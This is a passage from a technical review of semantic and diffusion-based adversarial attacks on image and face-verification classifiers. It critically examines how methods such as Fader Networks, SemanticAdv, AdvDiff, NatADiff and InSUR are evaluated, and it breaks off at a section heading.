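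### Results on 500 faces

Joshi and colleagues ran the Fader Network attack against the male/female classifier on 500 faces from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. In the supplement, they repeated it against an age classifier. The table gives accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attributes searched | Male/female classifier | Age classifier |
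|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52% | 70% |
| Age | 35% | – |
| Sex | – | 61% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 48% |
| Three attributes | 1–3% | 7–42% |

The male/female classifier's accuracy before the attack was 99.7% according to the paper and 95.6% according to its supplement. The discrepancy matters little here, because even the weakest attack in that column lowered accuracy by more than 40 points.

In Joshi and colleagues' table, attacks on several attributes are stronger than attacks on a single attribute. Their age results show the same pattern, and they describe those results as confirming that the attack improves with more attributes. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that single-attribute attacks are stronger. The pattern in the table is expected, because a search over three attributes can leave two of them unchanged, so with the same generator and a good optimiser it can't do worse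 than a search over one.

Changing nose shape lowered both classifiers' accuracy the most, which is surprising because glasses change a face far more visibly. One possible reason is that noses differ somewhat by sex and age, so their shape is useful for classification. In that case, a large enough change might also alter how a person would label the face, and the classifier's new label would not be an error. The nose control may also change other parts of the face. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they compare the classifier's answer for the altered photograph with the original photograph's label.

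The limit of ±3 adds to the doubt. CelebA's attribute labels are yes-or-no, so the Fader Network learned from faces with glasses and faces without. A setting of 3 for glasses is higher than any training label, so the decoder extrapolates. Joshi and colleagues chose the limit to keep the images valid, but it cannot guarantee that. A tester could rerun the search within the range of the training labels and see how many failures remain.

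Reconstruction error also affects some of the three-attribute results. Fader Networks that edit several attributes at once proved hard to train, so Joshi and colleagues also chained three single-attribute networks, each of which reconstructs the output of the one before. The errors accumulated, making the final faces less sharp. The age classifier's accuracy was 30% to 42% against the chains and 7% to 28% against the joint networks, so the blur did not make the chains stronger overall. However, a chain's success rate still includes the effect of three reconstructions as well as three edits.

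### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues also compare their method with attacks that may change every pixel by up to 1.74. According to their supplement, pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this bound allows a change of 87% of the full range, or about 222 of 255 levels on the usual 8-bit scale. A common bound for pixel attacks is 8 levels, about 28 times smaller.

The bound is so large that it hardly restricts the attacker. Any pixel between −0.74 and 0.74 can take any legal value, and a black pixel can become light grey. An attacker could replace a photograph of a woman with a photograph of a man almost exactly, and a classifier that then output "male" would be right. A pixel attack should therefore bring accuracy close to zero at this bound, and if it doesn't, the cause is poor optimisation.

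The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full allowance. Here the allowance is so large that, after clipping to the legal range, nearly every pixel ends up black or white regardless of its original value, and the face becomes a noise pattern. The classifier's answer to that image is little evidence of whether pixel changes or attribute changes are the greater threat.

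A per-pixel bound limits how much any pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. There is some reason to set a large bound, because adding glasses turns a few pixels in a small part of the face from nearly white to nearly black. But the same bound lets the pixel attack make changes that large everywhere in the image. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. A better comparison would run both attacks on the same photographs and count the confirmed failures.

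### A bound for linear classifiers

Joshi and colleagues also prove a result for a much simpler setting. The images of two classes, $y=\pm1$, come from two Gaussian clouds with means $y\theta^\star$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier labels an image $x$ by the sign of $\langle \hat w,x\rangle$, where $\hat w$ is a unit vector. The attacker may add $UU^{T}\delta$, where $U$ has $k$ orthonormal columns, one for each direction of change, and no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. The share of images on which an attack can succeed is then at most

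$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(\langle \hat w,\theta^\star\rangle-k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat w^{T}U\|_\infty\,\epsilon\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

provided that the bracket is not negative. Its first term is the margin, the distance by which an average image lies on the correct side. The second is an upper limit on how much of that margin the attack can remove. In it, $\|\hat w^{T}U\|_\infty$ is the classifier's strongest response to any one of the $k$ directions, and it is zero if the classifier ignores them all. The norm of $U$ limits how far the attack can move along these directions before some pixel exceeds $\epsilon$. (The published supplement has $\sqrt{k}$ in the statement of the theorem, but the proof arrives at $k$.)

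Suppose the margin is 3, $\sigma$ is 1 and each direction can remove at most 0.5 from the margin. The bound is 1.1% with no attack, 4.4% with one direction and 32% with three. The experiments showed a similar pattern, with three attributes doing more damage than one. However, 32% is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that any attack does that well.

The theorem does not extend to a GAN or a Fader Network. It assumes that adding glasses means adding the same pattern of pixel values, at some strength, to every face. A generator draws glasses to fit the face, and doubling the control value doesn't double the pixel changes, so no fixed $U$ describes its edits. Reconstruction error also changes the image before any edit, and the semantic attack has no $\epsilon$. The target is a deep network, which has no single $\hat w$. A linear approximation could be reasonable for a very small change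 to one face, but adding glasses is a larger change than that.

### Blending two feature maps

Qiu and colleagues chose a harder goal than Joshi's group. Their main target is face verification. The network turns each face into a vector called an embedding, and it accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold $\kappa$. They set $\kappa$ by the false positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the network wrongly accepts. The attack starts with one person's photograph $x$ and tries to make the network accept it as a particular other person, $x^{\mathrm{tgt}}$.

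They first edit one attribute with StarGAN, a GAN that redraws a face to fit a list of attributes. If $c$ is the original list and $c^{\mathrm{new}}$ is the same list with, say, blonde hair switched on, the edited face is $G(x,c^{\mathrm{new}})$. The simplest way to search between the two is to blend the lists with one number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$x^{*}=G\bigl(x,\;\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c^{\mathrm{new}}\bigr).$$

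For their own method, SemanticAdv, they split the generator into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder produces a feature map, which is a stack of grids (channels) of numbers inside the network. They compute one map with the old attributes and another with the new, and blend them with a tensor of weights $\beta$:

$$f^{*}=\beta\odot G_{\mathrm{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\mathrm{enc}}(x,c^{\mathrm{new}}), \qquad x^{*}=G_{\mathrm{dec}}(f^{*}).$$

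The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so every number in the feature map has its own weight between 0 and 1. The decoder redraws the original face when all weights are 1 and draws the plain edit when they are all 0.

The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\{\kappa,\;\Phi(x^{*},x^{\mathrm{tgt}})\}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distance between the embeddings. The first term stops falling once the distance reaches $\kappa$, because the network then accepts the pair. The second penalises differences between neighbouring weights,

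$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}}(\beta)=\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2+\sum_{h,w}\|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2,$$

with $h$ and $w$ as the row and column, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. This encourages patches of nearly constant weight within each channel. It does not compare one channel with another, so hundreds of channels at the same spot can each have a different weight.

### From one success to 1,280

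Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 1,280 people from CelebA, using 17 attributes, most of them related to hair, skin and expression. They counted an attack on a pair of faces as successful if any of the 17 edits worked. Against a 101-layer network, the results depended on where the blending happened. The weight counts in the table follow from the layer sizes in their supplement.

| What the search blends | Weights | Success at 1 in 1,000 | Success at 1 in 10,000 |
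|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute list | 1 | 0.08% | 0% |
| First map after down-sampling | 401,408 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second map after down-sampling | 401,408 | 100% | 98.44% |
| Last map before up-sampling | 401,408 | 100% | 99.45% |
| Map after the first up-sampling | 802,816 | 100% | 97.58% |
| Map after the second up-sampling | 1,605,632 | 99.69% | 73.52% |

The column headings give the false positive rate at which the network operates. A rate of 0.08% in 1,280 attempts is one success. A threshold that wrongly accepts one pair in 1,000 would accept about one of these pairs by chance, so the search over $\alpha$ had no measurable effect.

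Qiu and colleagues confirmed this by submitting the plain edits, with no search, and again counting the best of the 17. The success rates on their four networks were 0.08%, 0.16%, 0.16% and 0.31%, the same as with the search over $\alpha$. The unedited copies succeeded at most 0.23% of the time. Neither the reconstruction error nor the attribute explains the 100% success rate, which leaves the search over $\beta$.

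These low rates aren't comparable with the large drops that Joshi's group obtained with one control. Their attack only had to push a face across the boundary between two classes, and its controls could go well beyond the training labels. Qiu's group needed blonde hair to make a verification system accept one person as a specified stranger, with $\alpha$ confined to values between the original and the edit. Such a system is more likely to fail to recognise someone who has dyed their hair, and the 0.08% doesn't measure that.

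### Semantic edit or fine perturbation

The search has more numbers to adjust than a pixel attack on the same image would. The face version has 512 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, which gives the 401,408 weights in the table. That is more than ten times the 37,632 numbers in the image, which is 112 by 112 pixels with three colours. The version for street scenes has 1,024 channels on a 16 by 16 grid, which gives up to 262,144 weights for an image of 196,608 numbers. The effective number of weights can be lower, because a weight has no effect where the two feature maps agree and the smoothness term ties neighbouring weights together.

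Qiu and colleagues still regard the result as a semantic edit. Every blended feature lies between its value in the original and its value in the edit, so the final face should resemble both. Their difference images show changes concentrated around the edited attribute, while Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack spreads its changes over the whole picture. They also think that too little freedom harms image quality, and suggest this is one reason Joshi's results have blurred faces and visible artefacts. This is plausible, because a search with only one control may have to push that control to an extreme before the label changes.

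Qiu and colleagues supported the claim with a user study, described in their supplement. It collected 2,620 answers from 77 people. Participants saw an original and an adversarial face for two seconds and then chose the more reasonable-looking one. If the two were equally convincing, people would choose the adversarial face half the time. At the strictest setting, below 1 in 10,000, participants chose SemanticAdv's faces in 39.1% of trials and the pixel attack's in 30.3%, each give or take about 2 points. At 1 in 1,000, where the attack reached 100% success, participants chose SemanticAdv's faces 45.4% of the time.

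This is decent evidence that the faces look more natural than the pixel attack's, although 39.1% is clearly below half. But nobody asked the participants whether the face showed the requested attribute or was still the same person. An image can look natural even if its effect comes entirely from details that people don't notice.

Images that SemanticAdv made against one network fooled other networks more often than images from a pixel attack, or from a plain edit followed by a pixel attack. This is further evidence that the method does more than change an attribute such as hair colour and then add a pixel attack.

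There is reason to doubt that the attack by Qiu and colleagues works because of its semantic edits. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, all 17 attribute edits succeeded for 94% of the pairs. If adding earrings, removing a fringe and making the skin paler all make a face match the same other person, the choice of attribute explains very little. In their supplement, Qiu and colleagues credit the success to "adding adversarial perturbations through interpolation". The core attack function in their released code takes a decoder and two feature maps as inputs, but no attribute, so it would run just as well on two maps that differed for some other reason.

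The possible blends can be pictured as a box with the original's features at one corner and the plain edit's at the opposite corner. If all the weights are equal, the search moves along the diagonal between them, and the decoder produces something like a half-finished edit. With a separate weight for each feature value, the search can go anywhere in the box. Most points there combine features in ways that neither face does, such as taking one channel from the blonde version and the next from the original at the same location. The generator's training doesn't guarantee what the decoder will produce from these combinations.

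The success rate doesn't depend only on the number of weights. The last map in the table has four times as many weights as the best one, but its success rate at 1 in 10,000 is 26 points lower. That map lies close to the output, where blending features is probably similar to blending the two pictures, which may leave less scope for unusual results. The first map has as many weights as the best one but does even worse than the last one.

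At 1 in 10,000, success begins to depend on the attribute. Pale skin and glasses still worked fairly well, while raised eyebrows and an open mouth succeeded less than half the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that verification networks are more robust to changes of local shape than to changes of colour. But the ranking may partly reflect how many features the search could alter, since pale skin changes features over the entire face and raised eyebrows change very few.

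Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They attacked a network that marks 68 points on a face, trying to make it rotate the eye points by 90 degrees. The error relative to the attacker's target was 28.0 for unedited photographs. It fell to 8.6 when the edit added glasses, which cover the eyes, but only to 23.4 when it raised the eyebrows.

The experiments with defences don't settle the question either. JPEG compression, blurring and a coarser colour scale should remove the finest changes but leave a true change of hair colour. Both SemanticAdv and the pixel attack survived at 1 in 1,000, and SemanticAdv was only slightly ahead at 1 in 10,000. In another test, a network trained to withstand pixel attacks kept 46.7% accuracy against a pixel attack and 10% against SemanticAdv. However, the pixel attack was limited to 8 levels, while SemanticAdv had no limit. The test covered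 ten people, and the reported percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 images.

On balance, SemanticAdv is better described as a perturbation confined by an attribute edit than as an attribute edit itself. The edit limits where and how much the image can change, and probably makes the changes look more natural, but the search determines whether the network errs. It would be wrong to report that a verification network "fails on blonde hair" based only on the attack's 100% success rate.

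A more direct test would keep the layer fixed and vary the number of weights, starting with one for the whole map, then one for each of the 784 grid positions, and then one for every entry. At each stage, people would judge the misclassified images. The attribute would be a good explanation if most confirmed failures already appeared with a single weight, but not if they appeared only with separate weights for each channel. Qiu and colleagues compared layers, but not different numbers of weights within a layer.

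### When one attribute changes another

Both methods assume that the generator can change one attribute and leave the rest alone. In Joshi's method, the gradient with respect to a control $a_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\,\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial a_i},$$

where the sum runs over every pixel $p$. It includes the pixels of the glasses and also those of the jaw, if the control happens to affect the jaw. Suppose that one unit of "glasses" reduces the classifier's margin by 0.2 through the glasses and by 0.8 through a heavier jaw. The search receives only the total, 1.0, and increases the control. The tester then concludes that glasses fool the classifier, although they account for a fifth of the effect.

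The search stops at whatever setting changes the label, which is more likely to happen on faces where entanglement causes large side effects. The misclassified images can therefore contain a lot of leakage even when a random sample of edits has a low leakage score, so the tester should measure leakage again on the misclassified images alone.

Training a better generator is difficult because attributes go together in real faces. Joshi and colleagues found that Joint Fader Networks were very prone to mode collapse without careful tuning, and they suspect that the strong coupling between facial attributes caused this. Their chain of single-attribute networks avoids joint training, but each network can still have side effects.

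In SemanticAdv, entanglement can let the attack succeed without adding the intended attribute. If the "glasses" edit also changes the jaw, the original and edited feature maps differ in both places. The search can then set the weights to keep the original features around the eyes and take the edited ones around the jaw, which gives a face with a different jaw and no glasses. This would still count as a successful attack with glasses, because the objective has no term that rewards the presence of the attribute. Even with a well-disentangled generator, the search could leave out most of the glasses and keep only the features that affect the network's output.

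Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, tried to remove the entanglement before the attack. They built on the β-VAE, which multiplies a VAE's penalty on its latent codes by a factor greater than 1. This tends to make each number in the code control one feature, but it also makes the reconstructions blurrier, so they used a GAN's discriminator to recover some sharpness. They also trained a classifier to strip class information from the codes that the attack may change, so that, for example, thickening the strokes should not turn one digit into another.

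A code of 20 numbers was enough for handwritten digits. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the attack changes the stroke thickness of a 7 until the classifier labels it a 1. Twenty numbers could not produce natural-looking faces, so for those they used sets of feature maps, as Qiu's group had. Complicated images seem to need long codes, which are harder to interpret than short ones.

Later work adds loss terms that keep the search to the requested change. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026), which alters photographs to protect them from face-swapping software, uses an editor that optimises the latent code of a StyleGAN2 face. One of the editor's losses compares an attribute classifier's prediction with the requested strength of each attribute, and the method alternates between the editing objective and the adversarial one. Such a term would discourage the search from fooling the target without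 adding the glasses it was meant to add. But the attribute classifier is also a neural network, and a search with enough freedom may fool both networks, so people should still check that the attribute is there.

Another option is to compare the adversarial image with an ordinary one. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* measures how similar an adversarial image is to an exemplar that involves no attack. For an attribute search, the obvious exemplar is the same edit made without an attack. If that edit leaves the classifier's answer unchanged and the adversarial version looks the same to people, the classifier has still failed, but the attribute alone did not cause the failure.

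*DiffAttack* (2026) treats attribute conditioning as prior work and relies on Stable Diffusion for better control and variety. *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes several methods for faces that optimise a diffusion model's latent code, including one with a constraint on semantic consistency. The thousands of numbers in a latent code have no names, so such a constraint has to supply the meaning that a short list of attributes already has.

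## Searching the latent space of GANs and diffusion models

A tester can search a generator's whole latent code instead of adjusting a few named attributes. The search can then change features that nobody has labelled, and it doesn't need a starting photograph, because a random code also produces an image. But if the target classifier errs, the tester can't tell from the code which feature caused the error or whether the image's label is still correct.

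### The nearest code that changes the label

Zhao, Dua and Singh, in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, try to preserve the label by staying close to a real image. Their GAN $G$ turns codes into images, and their inverter $I$ estimates the code of a given image $x$. For a classifier $f$, the search looks for

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\|z-I(x)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z))\neq f(x).$$

The method needs no gradients, so Zhao and colleagues could test a random forest, which has none, as well as a neural network. (The genetic search that Maryam and colleagues used to compare families of generators also needs no gradients.) But Zhao and colleagues' method has to generate many images. The basic version tries 5,000 random codes, widens the search by 0.01 and tries again. For LeNet, an early neural network for digits, the nearest code that changed the label was 1.61 away on average, so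 the basic version would need about 800,000 images per digit. A faster version starts with a wide search and narrows it, which cuts the time to about a quarter.

Zhao and colleagues measure robustness by the distance $\|z^{*}-I(x)\|$. On 100 test digits, this distance averaged 1.24 for the random forest, which had 90.45% accuracy, and 1.61 for LeNet, which had 98.71%. Across 80 other classifiers, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger changes.

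However, the objective doesn't limit how far the search can go, so it continues until the classifier's label changes, even if the image has become a different digit. A perfect classifier would change its label only when the digit changed, so it would get the largest distances, and none of its "adversarial examples" would be errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can produce an image of a different class, and they saw this in some cases. The distance may still rank classifiers fairly, but the images found for the best classifiers are the least likely to be real errors.

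Their photographs of churches and towers have the same problem. The target classifier told the two apart with 71.3% accuracy, and the search changed its answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening the roof, narrowing the building or turning a tree into a tower. In the last case, "tower" may well be a correct label, because the image now contains one.

Reconstruction error can also produce a false alarm. If the classifier labels the unedited copy $G(I(x))$ differently from $x$, the search succeeds at distance zero. A tester can avoid this by starting only from images that the classifier labels the same as their copies.

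Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against LeNet. The questions covered how natural the images looked and how close they were to the originals, but not which digit each image showed.

### A new image of a requested class

Song and colleagues start from a random code $z^0$ instead of a photograph. Their conditional GAN takes the code and a requested class $y_s$, and the search changes the code to minimise

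$$-\log f(y_t\mid x)+\lambda_1 P(z)-\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid x),\qquad x=G(z,y_s).$$

Here $f(y_t\mid x)$ is the target classifier's confidence in a wrong class $y_t$, $c$ is the auxiliary classifier from the GAN's training, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. Each number in the code can move a small distance from its random starting value without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows with distance, and $P(z)$ is the average over the whole code. It resembles Zhao's distance, but there is no original image to stay close to. The penalty is there because searches from different starting codes might otherwise all end at the same image.

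Only the last term is meant to keep the image in the requested class during the search, and it relies on another neural network. Song and colleagues hope that $c$ and $f$ make largely unrelated mistakes. But the search uses the gradients of both, so it can also find images that $c$ assigns to the requested class but that don't look like it. *AT-GAN* (2019) similarly argues that a correct label from the auxiliary classifier doesn't guarantee a realistic-looking image, so the method needs human evaluation.

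Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each image, with an "N/A" option for images that didn't belong to any class, and used the majority's answer. On real handwritten digits, the majority chose the correct label 99.6% of the time, so careless labelling should have had little effect on the results.

Two of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had a mathematical guarantee that, for most digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter the label. Pixel attacks of that size could therefore succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues collected 1,000 misclassified images for each requested digit, and the workers confirmed the requested label for 86.6% and 88.8% of them, respectively. The guarantees still hold because they cover only small changes to existing digits, not newly generated ones.

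Song and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but every image in the sample had already fooled the classifier. The figures are therefore the share of misclassified images that workers confirmed as failures, and they don't count searches that never found a misclassified image. They are also averages across digits, and the results differed greatly between digits. When the requested digit was a 1, workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small change may easily turn it into something else.

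An image can show the right digit and still look artificial. When workers saw a real digit next to one of Song's generated digits, they picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For pixel attacks with similar success rates, they picked out the altered digit 88% to 93% of the time.

The search also worked against networks trained to withstand pixel attacks. Workers confirmed 85.2% of the images for handwritten digits, 84.2% for house numbers and 91.1% for male and female faces. When Song and colleagues gave the confirmed digits to other classifiers, an ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of real digits. The lowest accuracy among the other classifiers was 77.1%, so most of these failures were specific to the attacked network.

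### Two ways to steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model turns starting noise $x_T$ into an image $x_0$ through many denoising steps. A tester can treat all of the steps as one long function and search over its inputs:

$$\max_{x_T,\,c}\; L\bigl(f(x_0)\bigr),\qquad x_0=D_1(D_2(\cdots D_T(x_T,c)\cdots,c),c).$$

Here $D_t$ is one denoising step, $c$ is the embedding of the text prompt (the numbers that represent the text inside the model), and $L$ is the target classifier's loss. The search can change the noise, the embedding or both, and the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* places an earlier method, SD-NAE, in this group.

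The alternative is to push the image a little towards the wrong class at each step, as a method called AdvDiff does. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give its formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$u_t=-\frac{1}{\beta_t}\bigl[e(x_t)+\omega v_y\bigr]+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log f(\tilde y\mid x_t),\qquad v_y=e(x_t,y)-e(x_t).$$

The vector $u_t$ guides the denoising at step $t$, and $\beta_t$ is the noise level. The model predicts the noise in the image once without a class, $e(x_t)$, and once with the requested class, $e(x_t,y)$. The difference $v_y$ points towards images of that class, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the model follows it. The last term attacks the target classifier by using its gradient to push the image towards the wrong class $\tilde y$ with strength $s$.

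Early in the process, $x_t$ is almost pure noise, and most classifiers have only seen clean images. Collins and colleagues therefore show the classifier an estimate of the finished image,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\beta_t\,e(x_t,y)}{\alpha_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the strength of the image signal at step $t$.

Collins and colleagues also report a problem that better estimates don't solve. When they generated an image with and without the classifier's gradient, the two versions hardly differed, although the classifier got one of them wrong. They think this happens because the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural images while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the wrong label. The easiest way to satisfy both is a natural-looking image with a tiny adversarial perturbation. The result is much like a pixel attack on a generated image, even though the method sets no pixel limit.

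### When the search fools the generator

Hu and colleagues raise a different objection to searching through the whole sampler, that it's hard to tell whether the search has exploited a weakness in the classifier or in the generator. If the prompt asks for a canoe, the search can succeed by finding a canoe that the classifier mislabels, or by finding starting noise from which the generator draws a bathtub instead. If the classifier correctly labels that image "bathtub", an automatic test still counts an error because it expects "canoe". Each denoising step uses a neural network with its own weaknesses, and the gradient leads to whichever weakness is easier to exploit.

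Adjusting each sampling step separately reduces this risk because the gradient doesn't pass through the rest of the sampler. But Hu and colleagues point out that it makes the gradient less accurate. A change that fools the classifier at an early step may not fool it once the image is finished.

Their method, InSUR, makes a rough forecast of the finished image at each step. The forecast $g(x_t)$ uses the same diffusion model but jumps to the end in one to four large steps. InSUR adjusts $x_t$ until the forecast fools the classifier, then takes one normal denoising step:

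$$x_{t-1}=D_t\Bigl(\arg\max_{x'_t}\,L\bigl(f(g(x'_t))\bigr)\Bigr).$$

It also runs the sampler without an attack from the same intermediate image and keeps the two versions close:

$$\|x^{\mathrm{attacked}}_{t-1}-x^{\mathrm{plain}}_{t-1}\|_2<\delta.$$

In one comparison, the success rate rose from 43.3% without the forecast to 54.7% with a one-step forecast and 60.1% with up to four steps. The original objection still applies, though, because the gradient passes through the diffusion model up to four times. The limit $\delta$ provides most of the protection against getting a bathtub instead of a canoe, and it only works if the plain version shows a canoe.

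### Broader labels and an unattacked comparison

Hu and colleagues also changed how they count successes. ImageNet has separate classes for great white sharks and tiger sharks, but confusing the two is weak evidence that a classifier would fail in practice. The researchers therefore grouped related classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. If the prompt asks for a "boat, specifically, canoe", the attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer isn't any kind of boat. This should also reduce false alarms, because many people couldn't tell the two sharks apart either.

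The plain version of each image serves as a control. The relative success rate is

$$\frac{\text{pairs with a correctly classified plain image and a misclassified attacked image}}{\text{pairs with a correctly classified plain image}}.$$

Their test with 3D objects shows why a control is necessary. ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the generated objects without an attack and 2.8% after it, so most of the errors after the attack were there already. Without the control, the full 97.2% error rate would be attributed to the attack. The relative success rate was 92.2%, so the attack did work on the few objects that ResNet-50 had recognised.

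Most of these attacks use the gradients of one classifier, called the surrogate, to steer the search. The tester then gives the finished images to other classifiers. The table shows results with ViT-B, a transformer, as the surrogate, averaged over the target classifiers. It includes MI-FGSM (a standard pixel attack) and VENOM (another text-driven diffusion method). The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how different the plain and attacked images look and is 0 for identical images.

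| Method | Relative success, exact labels | Relative success, broader labels | LPIPS, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.4% | 25.7% | 0.205 |
| AdvDiff | 30.3% | 2.2% | 0.390 |
| SD-NAE | 51.7% | 33.6% | 0.459 |
| VENOM | 40.6% | 40.3% | 0.021 |
| InSUR | 69.7% | 55.4% | 0.038 |

InSUR had the highest success rate with both sets of labels and took about 7 seconds per image, compared with 24 for SD-NAE. Whether it has an advantage in every setting tested, as Hu and colleagues claim, seems to depend on the choice of $\delta$. At 2.5, the value used for the table, the pixel attack beat InSUR in one of eight comparisons, by 63.7% to 57.4%. That comparison used broader labels and a surrogate with extra image transformations.

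SD-NAE's high LPIPS is consistent with the objection that the method changes what the picture shows, but doesn't prove it, because a different picture of the same canoe would also get a high score. SD-NAE even had the best automatic score for image quality on exact labels. Hu and colleagues show examples in which SD-NAE's images depart from the prompt, but their main experiments don't count how often this happens.

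InSUR's attacked images have a lower LPIPS distance from their plain versions than the pixel attack's do, so the prompt seems to determine nearly all of what the picture shows, and the search makes only small changes. Hu and colleagues describe some of these changes as fog around a castle or different lighting on a jellyfish. A tester could check whether the fog causes the error by adding ordinary fog to the plain image and seeing if the label changes.

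The results also imply that the classifiers did badly on InSUR's plain images. With exact labels, 30.3% of the correctly classified plain images were still classified correctly after the attack, but accuracy on all the attacked images was 10.9%. The images that stayed correct made up at most 10.9% of the total, so at most about 36% of the plain images were classified correctly (10.9 divided by 30.3), assuming that this share was similar for each classifier. The same calculation gives at most 70% for SD-NAE. InSUR's 69.7% attack success rate was therefore measured on a minority of its images, probably those that were easiest to recognise.

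### Adding features of the wrong class

Collins and colleagues noticed that photographs which classifiers get wrong often contain features associated with another class. A classifier that relies on the sea to recognise sharks, for example, may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff tries to produce errors of this kind by replacing AdvDiff's $\omega v_y$ with

$$(1-\mu)\,\omega v_y+\mu\rho\, v_{y\cap\tilde y},$$

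where $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ points towards images that match a prompt naming both classes, such as "banana and burger". The number $\mu$, initially 0.2, sets how much the second prompt counts, and $\rho$ sets its strength. NatADiff also averages the classifier's output over several transformed versions of the image, such as crops and rotations, which weakens fine perturbations. At some steps it adds noise again and repeats the denoising, to repair damage to the image. One image takes about 103 seconds.

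Collins and colleagues tested NatADiff on nine ImageNet classifiers, using three of them in turn as the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NatADiff fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and the other eight classifiers 64.3% of the time on average. Their version of AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time and the other eight 38.9% of the time on average. These figures are for wrong classes chosen because their names are similar to the true class's name, as measured with CLIP. Such pairs may include the kind of near-synonyms that Hu's broader labels exclude.

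A more basic problem is also that a picture of a burger and a banana can reasonably have either label, so a classifier that predicts "banana" hasn't clearly made a mistake. If an attempt fails, NatADiff increases both $\mu$ and the strength of the classifier's gradient and tries again. This makes the wrong class more prominent until the surrogate predicts it, and by then people might choose that label too.

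Collins and colleagues expect their images to remain recognisable as the true class, but in their main experiments they measure only error rates and two automatic scores, FID and the Inception Score. Their highest average success rate over all nine classifiers was 73.2%, when they used ViT-H, a large transformer, as the surrogate and chose the wrong classes at random. They say that visible artefacts in these images inflated the figure.

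### Changing the starting noise as well

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines the two ways of steering. After each denoising step, it pushes the image towards the wrong class, as AdvDiff does. Once the image is finished, it also uses the classifier's gradient on that image to adjust the starting noise and runs the sampler again, three times in all. It applies this gradient directly to the noise instead of passing it back through the sampler, which saves memory and makes the search less able to exploit the generator. If a tester supplies a reference photograph, ScoreAdv copies the regions that matter most to the classifier into the new image.

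With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv fooled it 97.6% of the time and nine other ImageNet classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. AdvDiff's rates in the same test were 92.1% and 49.7%. ScoreAdv had a larger lead, about 5 to 7 points, on classifiers other than the surrogate when a different surrogate was used. The lead was 7.2 points with VGG19, but 2.7 points when the two MLP-Mixers, an unusual type of classifier, are excluded.

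Huang and Tang define an adversarial example as a generated image for which $f(x)$ equals the chosen wrong class. Like Joshi's, their definition doesn't include human judgment of the image. It uses the requested class as the true label, which is valid only if the generator always produces what the tester requests. Their main experiments compare image quality using FID and three measures of similarity between images, none of which tests whether the label is correct.

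### Starting from a photograph

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from a real photograph, whose label is known. They run the denoising backwards to find starting noise that reproduces the photograph. Slight changes to this noise can alter the whole picture, so before searching for an error, they train a small set of extra weights that makes the model reproduce this photograph even if the noise changes.

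The name comes from preference alignment, which tunes image models to human tastes. Here the preferences belong to an attacker, who wants an image that looks like the original and also fools the classifier. These goals conflict. When Jiang and colleagues pursued both at once, the search tended to fool the classifier by making the image look less like the original, a form of what they call reward hacking, so they train for likeness first.

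The attack combines a gradient through the whole sampler with an adversarial adjustment at each of the last ten steps. One version avoids computing the gradient through the sampler by treating the sampler as multiplication by a constant. The other computes the full gradient and saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the first version fooled nine other ImageNet classifiers 75.3% of the time on average, and the second fooled them 88.0% of the time.

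According to Hu's objection, the full gradient should also make the generator easier to exploit. The LPIPS scores show no sign of this, since the two versions score similarly against the original photographs, at 0.25 and 0.23. A third version changes the prompt embedding instead of the noise. Its images stay much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.09, but its success rate drops to 62.1%.

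As a control, Jiang and colleagues tested the classifiers on copies of the photographs that the model made without an attack. The classifiers got 7.6% of these copies wrong on average, compared with 6.8% of the originals, so reconstruction error explains very little of the 88.0%. However, their main experiments also use only automatic scores, so we don't know how many altered photographs kept their label.

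### Why errors on several classifiers don't confirm a failure

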